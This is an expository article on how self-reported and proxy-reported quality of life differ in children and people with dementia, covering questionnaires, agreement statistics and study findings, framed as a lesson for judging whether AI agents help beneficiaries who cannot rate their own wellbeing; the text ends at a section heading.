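# Differences between self-rated and proxy-rated wellbeing in children and people with dementia, and what they mean for checking AI agents

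## Self-ratings, proxy ratings and the problem of checking an AI agent

A child or a person with dementia can rate their own wellbeing, or a parent, relative or carer can rate it for them. The two ratings often differ. In a German health survey of 2003 to 2006, about 6,300 young people aged 11 to 17 rated their own self-esteem on a scale from 0 to 100, and a parent rated the same child on the same scale. Ellert, Ravens-Sieberer and colleagues (2011) report in *Determinants of agreement between self-reported and parent-assessed quality of life* that the young people's ratings averaged 58.4 and the parents' 67.4. But on family life, in the same survey, the parents' average was lower than their children's, at 76.4 compared with 81.9. In dementia the difference is more often in the same direction, with relatives and care staff giving the lower rating.

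Doctors, researchers and governments have accepted this disagreement between self-ratings and proxy ratings for decades, because for some people a proxy's rating is the only one they can get. Anyone who has to judge an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) now faces the same difficulty when the person it serves cannot say whether it helps.

### Quality of life and who rates it

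The World Health Organization defines quality of life as a person's own perception of their position in life, in the context of the culture and values they live in and in relation to their own goals and concerns. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024) start from this definition in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*. It is an awkward one for research on proxy ratings, because if quality of life is a perception, only the person has direct access to it. In practice, researchers work with questionnaire scores, and many of the questionnaires cover only health-related quality of life, the part that illness and treatment affect. Varni, Limbers and Burwinkle (2007), in *How young can children reliably and validly self-report their health-related quality of life?*, say that such a measure must cover at least physical, psychological and social health.

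A self-report is the person's own rating, whether they fill in a form alone or answer an interviewer. A proxy is someone who rates the person's life for them, such as a parent, relative, care worker or clinician. Researchers use proxies mostly out of necessity. According to Engel and colleagues, people with mild to moderate dementia can rate their own quality of life reliably, but memory, attention, judgement and insight then decline, and agitation or depression can make a person unwilling to answer the questions. Very young children cannot yet answer a questionnaire. Pain, distress and exhaustion stop other patients from answering, and *Who should measure quality of life?* points out that these may be exactly the patients whose ratings a clinician most needs. Leaving them out would also bias the evidence towards people well enough to answer. Varni and colleagues accept a parent's report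 as the main measure only when the child is too young, ill or otherwise unable to give one.

### The questionnaires

Most of the data in this field come from five questionnaires. The most common in dementia is the Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease scale (QOL-AD). An interviewer meets the person alone and asks about 13 areas of life, including energy, memory, friends and money. The person rates each area as poor, fair, good or excellent. Poor scores 1 point and excellent scores 4, so totals range from 13 to 52. Age UK's *Instructions for Interviewers* gives the wording of each question, such as "How has your mood been lately?" The interviewer may stop the session if the person cannot answer two or more questions. Family members rate the same 13 areas on a separate form.

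DEMQOL, also for dementia, has 28 scored questions about the past week, which an interviewer reads aloud while showing a card with the possible answers. In King's College London's *DEMQOL (version 4)*, the interviewer first asks how much the person has felt "cheerful", "lonely" or "fed-up", and the person chooses between "a lot", "quite a bit", "a little" and "not at all". The memory questions measure worry rather than ability. According to the interviewer manual, Brighton and Sussex Medical School's *DEMQOL and DEMQOL-Proxy*, if someone talks about what they can or cannot do, the interviewer should ask how much it worries them. A woman who forgets what day it is and does not mind will therefore score well on that question, though a relative watching her might find this hard to believe.

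The carer's version, DEMQOL-Proxy, has 31 scored questions, while the person's own form has 28, and some of the topics differ. King's College London's *DEMQOL* carer form includes worries about keeping clean and using money, which the person's form leaves out, and omits the person's questions about affection and about people not listening. *Factors associated with change over time in quality of life of people with dementia* gives the possible totals as 28 to 112 for the person and 31 to 124 for the carer, with higher scores being better on both. Subtracting one total from the other is therefore misleading. If a person and a carer both averaged 3 points a question, their totals would be 84 and 93, a nine-point difference due only to the number of questions.

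The EQ-5D is much shorter and suits any illness. The respondent ticks one statement under each of five headings: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the five-level adult form from the EuroQol Group (2009), the statements under the last heading run from "I am not anxious or depressed" to "I am extremely anxious or depressed". The respondent also rates overall health on a scale from 0 to 100. Analysts convert the five ticks into a single number called a utility, where 0 means dead and 1 means perfect health. The weights for that conversion come from surveys of the general public, so the patient (or proxy) describes the state of health and the public puts a value on it.

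Utilities affect which treatments get funded. NICE, which advises the health service in England on what to fund, multiplies utility by length of life to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years at a utility of 0.7 make seven QALYs. NICE then works out how much a new treatment costs for each extra QALY it brings.

The Pediatric Quality of Life Inventory (PedsQL) has 23 items on physical, emotional, social and school functioning. The child or parent marks how much of a problem each item has been over the past month, from 0 for never to 4 for almost always. Researchers then convert the answers to a scale on which "never" is 100, "sometimes" 50 and "almost always" 0, and average the results. Children aged five to seven choose from three answers matched to faces, from happy to sad. Parents' forms start at age two and children's at five, so a parent's score is the only one available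 for children aged two to four.

The German figures on self-esteem and family life come from KINDL-R, a questionnaire with 24 items about the past week. The items cover physical and psychological wellbeing, self-esteem, family, friends and school. Each has five possible answers, from never to always, and scores again run from 0 to 100. PedsQL and KINDL-R both have parallel versions for child and parent, so a difference in scores is easier to interpret than with DEMQOL.

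### Two ways of asking a proxy

A proxy asked "How is she?" can answer as she would, which Pickard and Knight (2005) named the proxy-patient perspective, or give their own opinion, which they named the proxy-proxy perspective. Dagne, Doherty and colleagues (2026) word one question both ways in *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies about someone else's health*. The proxy-patient version begins "How much pain do you think the patient would say they are experiencing" and adds the assumption that the patient could communicate. The proxy-proxy version is "How much pain do you think the patient is experiencing?"

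Kinchin (2025), in *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline*, describes two gaps between ratings in dementia. The inter-rater gap is the difference between the person's self-report and the proxy's attempt to answer as the person would. The intra-proxy gap is the difference between that attempt and the proxy's own opinion.

Suppose a man with mild dementia rates his mood as "good", which is 3 points on the QOL-AD. His son expects him to say "good" but would himself say "fair", which is 2 points. The inter-rater gap is zero because the son knows his father's view, and the intra-proxy gap is one point because he doesn't share it. In another family, the father also says "good", but the son expects him to say "fair" and would say "fair" himself. Here the inter-rater gap is one point because the son has misread his father, and the intra-proxy gap is zero. A researcher who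 asked both sons only for their own opinion would record "fair" twice, and could not tell which son knowingly disagreed with his father and which had misread him.

Engel and colleagues use "inter-rater gap" more broadly, for the difference between a self-report and a proxy's rating from either perspective. In dementia, this gap was about twice as wide when proxies gave their own opinion (the proxy-proxy perspective) as when they answered as they thought the patient would (the proxy-patient perspective). Of the 635 comparisons Engel and colleagues drew from 96 studies, 79% used the proxy-proxy perspective, 10% used the proxy-patient perspective, and 11% were unclear.

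The questionnaire usually determines which perspective a proxy takes. Relatives filling in the QOL-AD give their own view of the person's situation, as do carers using the EuroQol Group's *Proxy version of the EQ-5D-Y* (2014), the children's form of the EQ-5D. Its instructions tell carers not to answer on the child's behalf. For adults, EuroQol used to offer a version for each perspective. Dagne and colleagues report that it now supplies only the proxy-proxy version, in which proxies give their own view, although researchers can get permission to change the wording. The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit, a questionnaire about the effects of care services, has proxies answer from both perspectives.

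DEMQOL-Proxy counts as a proxy-patient measure, but its wording is less clear than that label. The carer should give the answer that best describes how the relative has felt and, "if possible", the answer the relative would give, though the two can differ. If a carer objects that nobody can know another person's feelings, the interviewer replies that probably no one knows the relative better and asks for the answer that best describes how the carer thinks the relative has felt, which is very close to asking for the carer's own opinion. Dagne and colleagues also found no evidence on whether proxies keep to the perspective they are given, so proxies may not have answered from the perspective a study reports.

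Carers have no settled preference either. Dagne and colleagues asked 29 carers of people with dementia which approach would be most useful for telling a health professional about pain. Eleven chose answering as the person would, 7 chose answering from their own viewpoint, and 10 said either. The sample is very small and came entirely from an online course about dementia, but it gives little support to the idea that one perspective comes naturally to everyone.

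### Now, once, later or never

How informative a proxy's rating is depends on whether the person has ever been able to rate their own wellbeing. Many people with proxies can do so now, including most people with mild dementia and most schoolchildren, so researchers can collect both ratings and measure the gap directly. Nearly all the research is on this group. In the studies that Engel and colleagues reviewed, participants with dementia scored an average of 18.8 out of 30 on a standard test of memory and thinking, which corresponds to moderate impairment.

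A person with advanced dementia could once rate her own wellbeing. She may have left old ratings and stated wishes, and someone may have compared a relative's ratings with hers while she could still answer. Kinchin proposes planned "proxy calibration windows", in which carers learn to read the person's preferences while the person can still correct them. The idea is untested, and it works best if a carer's errors stay the same as the disease advances. Kinchin's summary of the evidence gives some reason to doubt that they do, since the gap between self-reports and carers' own opinions tends to widen as cognition declines.

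A small child has no earlier self-report to consult. A later one can help, but it will come from an older child who has other concerns and may remember little of being three. Some people, such as an adult with a profound intellectual disability from birth, never could report and never will, so there is no self-report at any age against which to test a proxy's rating.

Researchers can measure the gap between self-ratings and proxy ratings only in people who can report for themselves, but proxies matter most for people who cannot. *Exploring the views of being a proxy from the perspective of unpaid carers and paid carers* warns that comparisons between the two kinds of rating may not apply to people who cannot report. Dagne and colleagues further conclude that agreement with self-reports is a poor main test of a proxy's quality.

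### The checking problem

Public bodies already use proxy ratings to judge treatments and services. In 2024 NICE turned down lecanemab, a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease. Kinchin notes that NICE's appraisal raised the concern that proxy-reported quality of life might have made the utility values too low. Kinchin also argues that patients are missing out on such drugs partly because of how researchers measure their quality of life, though the appraisal does not show that self-reports would have changed the decision. Australia's national quality programme for aged care uses proxy ratings for residents whose dementia is too severe for them to answer. *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* points out that mixing those ratings with self-reports could affect league tables of care homes.

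A company, regulator or hospital checking an AI agent wants to know whether the beneficiary, the person the agent is meant to serve, is better off. If the beneficiary cannot give a view, the checker too must rely on a proxy. If the proxy's rating rises after the agent starts work, the beneficiary's life may have improved, or the proxy may see everything slightly more positively because they have more sleep and less paperwork. A flat rating is no easier to interpret, since the agent may be useless or may be helping in ways the proxy never sees.

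Two invented beneficiaries illustrate the problem. Ruth is 86 and has advanced dementia. She lives at home, speaks a few words a day and cannot follow the QOL-AD questions, although she answered them at a memory clinic seven years ago, when her dementia was mild. An AI agent books her care workers, orders her meals and medicines, rearranges visits when someone is ill, and sends a weekly summary to her daughter Helen, who lives two hours away. Every three months Helen fills in DEMQOL-Proxy for the company that runs the agent.

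Danny is four. His AI companion, a talking toy, tells him stories and plays word games with him for about an hour a day, mostly while his father cooks. Danny can say that he likes it, but he is a year too young for the PedsQL faces. The Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a US rehabilitation hospital, lists the children's EQ-5D as usable from age four, though at that age an interviewer must ask him the questions or a proxy must answer them. The toy's maker sends a questionnaire to Danny's father.

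## How disagreement between raters is measured

Suppose four people rate their own wellbeing at 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Proxy A rates them at 40, 50, 60 and 70, and proxy B rates them at 80, 70, 60 and 50. Proxy A's ratings are always ten points below the self-ratings but put the four people in the same order. Proxy B's ratings have the same average as the self-ratings but put the four people in reverse order. Researchers use several statistics to measure agreement, and the choice of statistic determines which proxy agrees better with the self-ratings.

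### Differences between averages

The mean difference is the average self-rating minus the average proxy rating, so it is positive when proxies rate lower. It is 10 for proxy A and 0 for proxy B. This is the right statistic for someone who only wants to know whether replacing self-reports with proxy ratings would shift a group's average. But gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so the mean difference can be small even when individual pairs disagree widely. In the German survey, parents' total scores averaged only 1.6 points above their children's, but Ellert and colleagues found an average gap of 8.2 points when they ignored direction.

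A ten-point difference may be large on one questionnaire and small on another. To allow for this, the standardised mean difference (SMD) divides the mean difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. The four self-ratings have a standard deviation of 12.9, which gives proxy A an SMD of 0.77 and proxy B an SMD of 0. In the German survey, the nine-point gap on self-esteem is an SMD of 0.54, ignoring its direction, and the gap on family life is 0.36.

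### Correlation and the ICC

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether people who rate themselves higher also get higher ratings from the proxy. Proxy A scores a perfect 1 and proxy B scores −1. Adding the same amount to every proxy rating doesn't change the correlation, so it can be high even when the gap between raters is large. Bray, Noyes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the health-related quality of life of children with impaired mobility*, had usable EQ-5D answers from 11 children who used wheelchairs and from a parent of each. The correlation was strong, at 0.67, but on a scale where 0 is the value for being dead, the average utility was 0.24 from the children's answers and 0.01 from the parents'.

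The intraclass correlation (ICC) can take both ranking and offset into account. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that the theory treats each score as a sum of four parts: the population average, the person's true distance from that average, the rater's bias, and noise. The ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people. It has two main versions:

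consistency ICC = person variance ÷ (person variance + noise variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = person variance ÷ (person variance + rater-bias variance + noise variance)

Proxy A has a consistency ICC of 1, because there is no noise, and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.77, because that version also counts the offset. (The 0.77 matches the SMD by coincidence.) For proxy B, the consistency formula gives −1 and the absolute-agreement formula gives −2, but a share of variance can't be negative. Liljequist and colleagues regard a negative ICC as a bad estimate, which is most likely in small samples, and this one has only four people.

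*Health-Related Quality of Life in Kindergarten Children with Developmental Language Disorder* reports negative values for the total score and for emotional functioning, which means that, on average, mothers differed more from their own children than the children differed from each other.

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, call ICC values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. The pooled figure of 0.30 for dementia in the review by Engel and colleagues is poor on this scale. But Koo and Li also warn that an ICC can be low because the people in the study are very similar. If the noise variance is 100 and the person variance is 300, the consistency ICC is 0.75. If the same raters assess a group whose person variance is only 50, the ICC drops to 0.33, even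 though the noise in their ratings is unchanged.

### Kappa

Many questions have only a few possible answers, such as "no problems" or "some problems". Two raters will sometimes choose the same one by luck, and kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If scores of 65 or more count as "good", proxy A agrees with three of the four people. We would expect agreement with two by chance, so kappa is 0.5. Proxy B agrees with none of them, so kappa is −1.

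Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most cases, if nearly all the ratings fall in one category. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because almost all the dogs passed. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that about half the dogs passed, still with 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

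The same thing happens with proxies. Gebresillassie, Belay and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric evaluation of the EQ-5D-Y-3L in Ethiopian pediatric inpatients*, compared 957 children's answers with their carers' on admission to hospital and again on discharge. On the question about feeling worried, sad or unhappy, agreement rose from 72.8% to 89.5% while kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.15. (The paper labels the percentages "exact agreement", but they fit its kappas only if answers one level apart earn half credit.) By discharge, 85% of the children and 90% of the carers chose "no problems", so chance alone would give about 88% agreement with half credit for near misses. Few unhappy children were left to identify, so the low kappa doesn't mean that carers had become worse at reading their children.

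### How far apart individual pairs are

Bland-Altman limits of agreement show how far apart a single pair of ratings is likely to be, which a doctor needs to know when seeing one child and one parent. The limits are the mean difference between paired ratings plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and about 95% of the differences should fall between them. Proxy A's differences are all 10, so both limits are 10 and adding 10 points to each of Proxy A's ratings would correct them. Proxy B's limits are −51 and 51.

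The limits of agreement can be wide even when the mean difference is zero and the correlation is high. *Disease-specific quality of life after thoracoscopic repair of esophageal atresia* compared the ratings of 12 children born with a blocked gullet with those of their parents. The mean difference was 0.00 and the correlation was 0.83, but the limits were −0.62 and 0.62. The children's own scores had a standard deviation of 0.56, so a parent's rating could differ from their child's by a whole standard deviation.

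Researchers have to decide how wide the limits of agreement can be before they count as too wide. Bray and colleagues accepted a total width of up to 0.50 on scales with a maximum of 1, which seems generous, but the EQ-5D exceeded it with a width of 1.04.

A simpler approach is to count the pairs that agree, which requires a cut-off. The usual one is half a standard deviation. *Parent–child-agreement on health-related quality of life and its determinants* traces it to a review by Norman and Sloan, who found that people with chronic conditions generally notice a change in their quality of life once it reaches about that size. Applying this finding to a gap between two people's ratings, rather than a change in quality of life, is a convention. With a cut-off, a small difference in ratings can also greatly change how many pairs count as agreeing. In the example, half a standard deviation is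 6.5 points, and no pair agrees for either proxy. If proxy A's offset were six points instead of ten, all four of A's pairs would agree.

| Statistic | Question | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Do the averages differ? | 10 | 0 |
| SMD | How big is that difference compared with the spread of scores? | 0.77 | 0 |
| Correlation | Do both raters rank people alike? | 1 | −1 |
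| Consistency ICC | Do the scores match, apart from a constant offset? | 1 | −1 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | Do the scores themselves match? | 0.77 | −2 (not meaningful) |
| Kappa, cut at 65 | Do they choose the same category more often than by luck? | 0.5 | −1 |
| Limits of agreement | How far apart might one pair be? | 10 to 10 | −51 to 51 |
| Within half a standard deviation | What share of pairs are close? | 0% | 0% |

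### Children with chronic pain

In *An observational study of patient versus parental perceptions*, Vetter, Bridgewater and McGwin (2012) used most of these methods on one group of families. They recruited 99 patients aged 8 to 17 at a pain clinic in Alabama. Each patient and one parent, nearly always the mother, filled in the PedsQL separately before the first appointment.

The children's total scores averaged 54.4 and the parents' averaged 50.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physical health averages were almost identical, at 44.4 and 44.5. The difference was significant only on psychosocial health, where the parents' average was five points lower. The ICC for the total score was 0.61, which is moderate, but the lower end of its confidence interval (0.47 to 0.72) was in the poor range.

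Even when the averages are close, a parent's score can be a poor substitute for their own child's. Vetter and colleagues also counted the pairs whose scores were less than 4.5 points apart, the smallest difference that clinicians usually treat as meaningful on the PedsQL. Only 30% of pairs were that close on the total score, and only 23% on physical health, where the averages had matched almost perfectly. Across the three scores, the limits of agreement ran from about −41 to 41, so a child who scored 50 might have a parent who rated them near 10 or near 90.

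The 30% figure is partly the result of a strict cut-off. Vetter and colleagues allowed a difference of 4.5 points, whereas half a standard deviation of the children's total scores is about 10 points. In *The proxy problem anatomized*, Sattoe, van Staa and Moll (2012) used half a standard deviation as the cut-off for 584 chronically ill Dutch adolescents and their parents. On a ten-question measure of quality of life, 43% of pairs agreed, and the ICC was 0.42, lower than in Alabama. Yet Sattoe and colleagues concluded that the problem with proxies may be smaller than the literature suggests, while Vetter and colleagues called agreement in theirs relatively poor.

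Sattoe and colleagues base part of their case on most pairs falling within the limits of agreement. This is weak evidence, because the limits are set to contain about 95% of pairs however badly the raters agree. In their study, the gaps had a standard deviation of 17.1 points, which puts the limits at roughly −32 and 35. Significance tests are also a poor guide, because they depend heavily on the number of pairs. Sattoe and colleagues report a mean difference of 1.3 points as significant, but the 4.3-point difference in the much smaller Alabama study was not.

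### A rating equation

None of these statistics explains why a proxy gave a particular score. Liljequist and colleagues' model has a single term for a rater's bias, but a proxy's bias can have several sources, and it helps to write them out:

proxy rating = constant + b × wellbeing + c × the proxy's own state + d × the proxy's beliefs about the service + error

self-report = wellbeing + the self-report's own error

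"Wellbeing" here means how the person is really doing, which nobody can observe directly. The constant is the proxy's general tendency to rate high or low, and b is how much the proxy's rating changes when wellbeing rises by one point. If the four self-ratings are free of error, proxy A has a constant of −10 and a b of 1, and proxy B has a constant of 130 and a b of −1. A more realistic proxy might have a constant of 30 and a b of 0.5, and would rate the four people at 55, 60, 65 and 70. These ratings differ by only half as much as the people's wellbeing does.

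The number c measures the effect of the proxy's own mood, health or tiredness on the rating, and d measures the effect of the proxy's opinion of a service the person receives, such as a care agency or an AI agent. In the Alabama study, parents with better mental health gave their children higher psychosocial scores, with a correlation of 0.31. This might be the effect that c measures, or happier parents might have happier children. The psychosocial scores the children gave themselves had a correlation of 0.20 with their parents' mental health, which is not much lower, and the parents' overall health did not predict the size of the gap between the two sets of scores.

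The self-report also needs an error term, because people mishear questions, tick the wrong box or forget most of the week they are rating. Defining quality of life as the person's own perception does not reduce that error to zero.

Subtracting the proxy's rating from the self-report gives the gap:

gap = (1 − b) × wellbeing − constant − c × the proxy's own state − d × the proxy's beliefs + the self-report's error − the proxy's error

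A researcher who has only the two ratings can calculate the gap between them but can't tell how much each rater's error contributes to it. Suppose a girl's true wellbeing is 60. If she rates it 60 and her mother rates it 50, the gap is 10 because the mother is wrong. The gap is also 10 if the girl rates it 70 and her mother rates it 60, but in that case the girl is wrong.

Researchers often still attribute the disagreement to one rater's error. Vetter and colleagues write that parents appear to overestimate the harm that chronic pain does to their children. In *Agreement between child self-report and parent-proxy report for functioning*, Hanania, Edwards George and colleagues (2024) studied 127 children with chronic pain, mostly from online support groups. They say instead that parents underestimate how much pain interferes with their children's lives, although one of their tests found no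 significant difference between the two sets of scores. Both conclusions treat the child's answer as the truth. Ellert and colleagues acknowledge that they set the child's rating as the reference point "arbitrarily".

Treating the child's own rating as the correct one can create a pattern by itself. In their German study, Ellert and colleagues found that the higher young people rated their own lives, the more likely their parents were to "underestimate" them, on every part of the questionnaire. Suppose all the children in a group have a true wellbeing of 70, but half rate themselves 80 and half 60. If their parents all correctly say 70, they will seem to underestimate the high scorers and overestimate the low scorers, though only the children have made any error. This may not explain the whole German result, but it would produce some of it.

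Close agreement can also mislead. Suppose that when Ruth answered the QOL-AD at the memory clinic seven years ago, Helen rated her too, and both had just heard reassuring news from the doctor. Each might have scored Ruth's life a few points higher than she would have the day before. There would be no gap between their ratings, even though both were too high. The standard ICC model assumes that errors in different ratings are independent, so their shared error would be counted in the ICC as a real difference between Ruth and the clinic's other patients. If many families shared errors in this way, the ICC would go up.

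## The gap in dementia

On the QOL-AD, the 13-question scale that most dementia studies use, people with dementia rate their own lives about four points higher than their proxies do. Engel and colleagues pooled 130 comparisons of total scores in which the proxies gave their own opinion. Self-reports averaged 34.7 out of 52, and proxy ratings averaged 30.4. The gap is about the same as if proxies marked four of the 13 areas of life one step lower, such as "fair" instead of "good". On the older, three-level version of the EQ-5D, the average utility was 0.72 from self-reports and 0.55 from proxies' own opinions.

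Across all the questionnaires, the SMD was 0.532 when proxies gave their own opinion (the proxy-proxy perspective) and 0.250 when they answered as they thought the person would (the proxy-patient perspective). It was 0.594 in the 72 comparisons where the studies did not make clear which perspective the proxies took. The pooled ICC of 0.30 comes from much less evidence, 17 comparisons in six of the 96 studies.

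These figures are averages of very different results. Engel and colleagues report an I² of 98% for the proxy-proxy comparisons and 95% for the proxy-patient ones, and they treat anything above 75% as considerable. I² estimates the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The studies recruited people at different stages of dementia, some living at home and others in care homes, and used different questionnaires, so a new study could easily find a gap much larger or smaller than 0.53. The confidence interval around that figure (0.456 to 0.609) is probably too narrow, because the same people can supply many of the comparisons. At least 349 of the 635 comparisons are scores for a single area of life, such as energy or friends, and a study that reports 13 areas supplies 13 comparisons. Engel and colleagues describe no correction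 for this.

Newer studies mostly also find that carers give lower ratings than patients. Keramat, Dao-Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the agreement between self- and proxy-reported responses*, compared ratings from 77 Australians and their carers on the AD-5D, a utility questionnaire designed for dementia. Self-reports averaged 0.667 and carers' reports 0.523. Montiel‐Velazquez, Celaya‐Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Quality of Life in patients with mild to moderate Dementia*, found almost no gap in Mexico City, with QOL-AD averages of 34.1 for patients and 33.8 for carers. But the study had only 21 pairs, and its p-value of 0.88 implies a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so the result is still only just compatible with the usual four-point gap.

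### Mild, moderate and severe dementia

The gap widens as dementia advances, but there is less evidence for the later stages. Only 84 of the 635 comparisons in the review by Engel and colleagues come from a group at a single stage of dementia. The table gives the SMDs for the ones where the perspective was clear, with the number of comparisons in brackets. A positive SMD means proxies gave lower ratings.

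| Stage | Proxy-proxy (own opinion) | Proxy-patient (as the person would answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.389 (26) | −0.085 (3) |
| Moderate | 0.736 (24) | −0.128 (2) |
| Severe | 1.277 (4) | 0.534 (1) |

A reasonable amount of data supports the rise from mild to moderate in the proxy-proxy column. The severe figure comes from four comparisons. The proxy-patient column comes from six in total, which is too few to say whether proxies at the milder stages expect people to rate themselves higher than they actually do. The studies also used different cutoffs between stages.

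Landeiro, Mughal and colleagues (2020) found a similar trend on the EQ-5D in *Health-related quality of life in people with predementia Alzheimer's disease*. Self-reports and proxy ratings did not differ significantly in mild cognitive impairment, which can come before dementia, but they did from mild dementia onwards. In severe dementia, the average utility was 0.82 from self-reports and 0.36 from proxies. An analyst calculating QALYs would therefore give a year of life with severe dementia more than twice as much weight using self-reports as using proxy ratings.

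However, Landeiro and colleagues averaged the self-reports and the proxy ratings separately, and many studies supplied only one of the two, so the 0.82 and the 0.36 describe different groups of people. People with severe dementia who can still answer a questionnaire are also unusual. *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations* (Hussain, Keetharuth and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two studies of people living at home and one trial in care homes. In the care home trial, only 35% of the residents' EQ-5D forms were complete, compared with 77% of the forms from staff. The residents who left answers out had more severe dementia on average, and nobody knows how they would have rated themselves.

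Studies that measure the gap within each pair of patient and proxy avoid part of this problem. In *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, Schiffczyk and colleagues (2010) compared the gap in each pair with the patient's score on a standard test of memory and thinking. Patients with lower scores tended to have wider gaps (correlation −0.43), and the link was weaker but still present among patients who scored 20 or more out of 30. Hussain and colleagues found that the ICC between people and their relatives on the newer, five-level EQ-5D (EQ-5D-5L) fell from 0.36 in mild dementia to 0.18 in moderate and 0.10 in severe dementia, although the confidence interval for severe dementia ran from 0 to 0.44. Between mild and severe dementia, kappa fell from 0.60 to 0.04 for mobility but rose from 0.43 to 0.61 for pain, probably by chance because the sample was small.

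Dementia can't be the only cause of the gap, because relatives also give lower ratings to people without it. In *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, 63 Australian care home residents and a relative of each filled in the QOL-ACC, a six-question utility measure for people who receive aged care. The 22 residents with no cognitive impairment gave themselves an average score of 0.79, while their relatives, giving their own opinions, gave them an average of 0.72. Among the 41 with mild to moderate impairment, the averages were 0.76 and 0.64.

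### Does the perspective matter?

Based on the pooled SMDs, the gap appears to halve when proxies are asked to answer as the person would, but two results in the same review don't seem to fit this. On the QOL-AD, the pooled gap was 4.18 points when proxies gave their own opinion and 4.30 when they answered as the person would. On DEMQOL, which counts as a proxy-patient measure, proxies gave higher scores than the people themselves, averaging 94.3 compared with 92.2.

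The DEMQOL result is probably due to the forms, because the carer's form has three more scored questions than the person's. If the studies used the standard totals, the people averaged 3.29 points a question and the carers 3.04, on a scale from 1 to 4. The carers' ratings were therefore a quarter of a point lower, close to the difference of a third of a point on the QOL-AD. Utilities calculated from DEMQOL answers, which put both raters on the same scale, were also lower for the proxies (0.69) than for the people (0.74), though that difference is not statistically significant.

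This also affects the main comparison, because DEMQOL totals make up 18 of the 62 proxy-patient comparisons and none of the proxy-proxy ones. If each total understates the gap, the pooled SMD of 0.250 is too low, and some of the apparent benefit of the proxy-patient perspective comes from the three extra questions on the proxy form.

A fairer test is to ask the same proxies to answer both as the person would and from their own point of view. Engel and colleagues found two studies that did this. In a 2012 study by Bosboom and colleagues, people with Alzheimer's disease averaged 34.7 on the QOL-AD. Their carers averaged 32.1 when they answered as the person would and 29.5 when they gave their own opinion, leaving gaps of 2.6 and 5.2 points. In a 2016 study by Leontjevas and colleagues, the average EQ-5D utility was 0.609 from self-reports, 0.555 from proxies answering as the person would and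 0.492 from proxies' own opinions. In both studies, the gap was roughly half as large when proxies answered as the person would. The pooled QOL-AD figures probably miss this because only four comparisons had proxies answer that way.

The QOL-ACC study also asked the same relatives both ways, with a different result. Across all 63 residents, self-reports averaged 0.768, compared with 0.666 for the relatives' own opinions and 0.642 for their attempts to answer as the resident would. The attempts were slightly further from the self-reports, though the two proxy averages did not differ significantly. On a measure of agreement that accounts for both ranking and offset, the attempts scored slightly higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.51. Every relative gave their own opinion first, which may have influenced their second set of answers.

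In these three studies, the proxy-patient perspective seems to bring a proxy's rating closer to the self-report in some groups, but the two are not interchangeable. In the QOL-ACC study, the limits of agreement were more than 0.85 apart under both perspectives, which is over half the range of possible scores.

### Behind the averages

*Discrepancies between self- and proxy-rated quality of life in people living with dementia* (Buchholz, Engel and colleagues, 2024) found that people with dementia rated their own quality of life higher than their relatives and other informal carers did. Across 174 pairs in Germany, the average utility score was 0.75 from the people with dementia and 0.68 from the carers, who gave their own opinion of the person. Specially trained nurses interviewed each person and carer separately with the EQ-5D-5L. The people with dementia lived at home and were about 80 on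 average, and most had mild or moderate impairment.

Only nine pairs (5%) gave the same answers under all five headings. In 48% of pairs, the carer gave a worse rating than the person did under at least one heading and a better rating under none. In 17% it was the other way round, and in 29% the carer's ratings were better under some headings and worse under others. These differences partly cancel out, so the gap in average utility is much smaller than the disagreement within pairs. Agreement was lowest on usual activities, such as housework and leisure (kappa 0.23), and highest on pain (0.40).

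The direction of a carer's error, if it was one, depended on how the person had answered. Carers tended to report more problems than the person did when the person reported none or slight ones, and fewer when the person reported moderate or worse problems. Buchholz and colleagues return to this pattern in a 2025 summary, *Health-related Quality of Life in People living with Dementia*, and suggest that carers choose an answer near the middle of the scale because they are unsure.

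Adding up the answers under all five headings gives a way to check that explanation:

| Answer | People with dementia | Carers |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 359 | 243 |
| Slight problems | 246 | 220 |
| Moderate problems | 141 | 245 |
| Severe problems | 101 | 121 |
| Extreme problems | 23 | 41 |

The totals look more like a general shift towards worse answers, perhaps with some bunching in the middle, than like carers avoiding both ends of the scale. Carers chose the middle answer far more often than people with dementia did, but they also chose "extreme problems" nearly twice as often. If they had been avoiding both ends, they would have chosen it less often.

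Part of the pattern would appear even if the carers had made no errors. Of the 58 people whose own answers gave a utility above 0.9, 23 had reported no problems under any heading, so their carers could only agree or rate them lower. Errors in the self-reports would add to the pattern, as they may have in the German survey of young people and their parents. Buchholz and colleagues adjusted their analysis for memory, depression, daily functioning and the burden of care, but those adjustments do not remove such errors.

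Carers' answers are hard to use in place of the person's, whichever rater is wrong. Adding 0.07 to every carer's utility rating would correct the group average, but it would widen the gap wherever the carer had already given a higher rating than the person.

### Relatives, care staff and nurses

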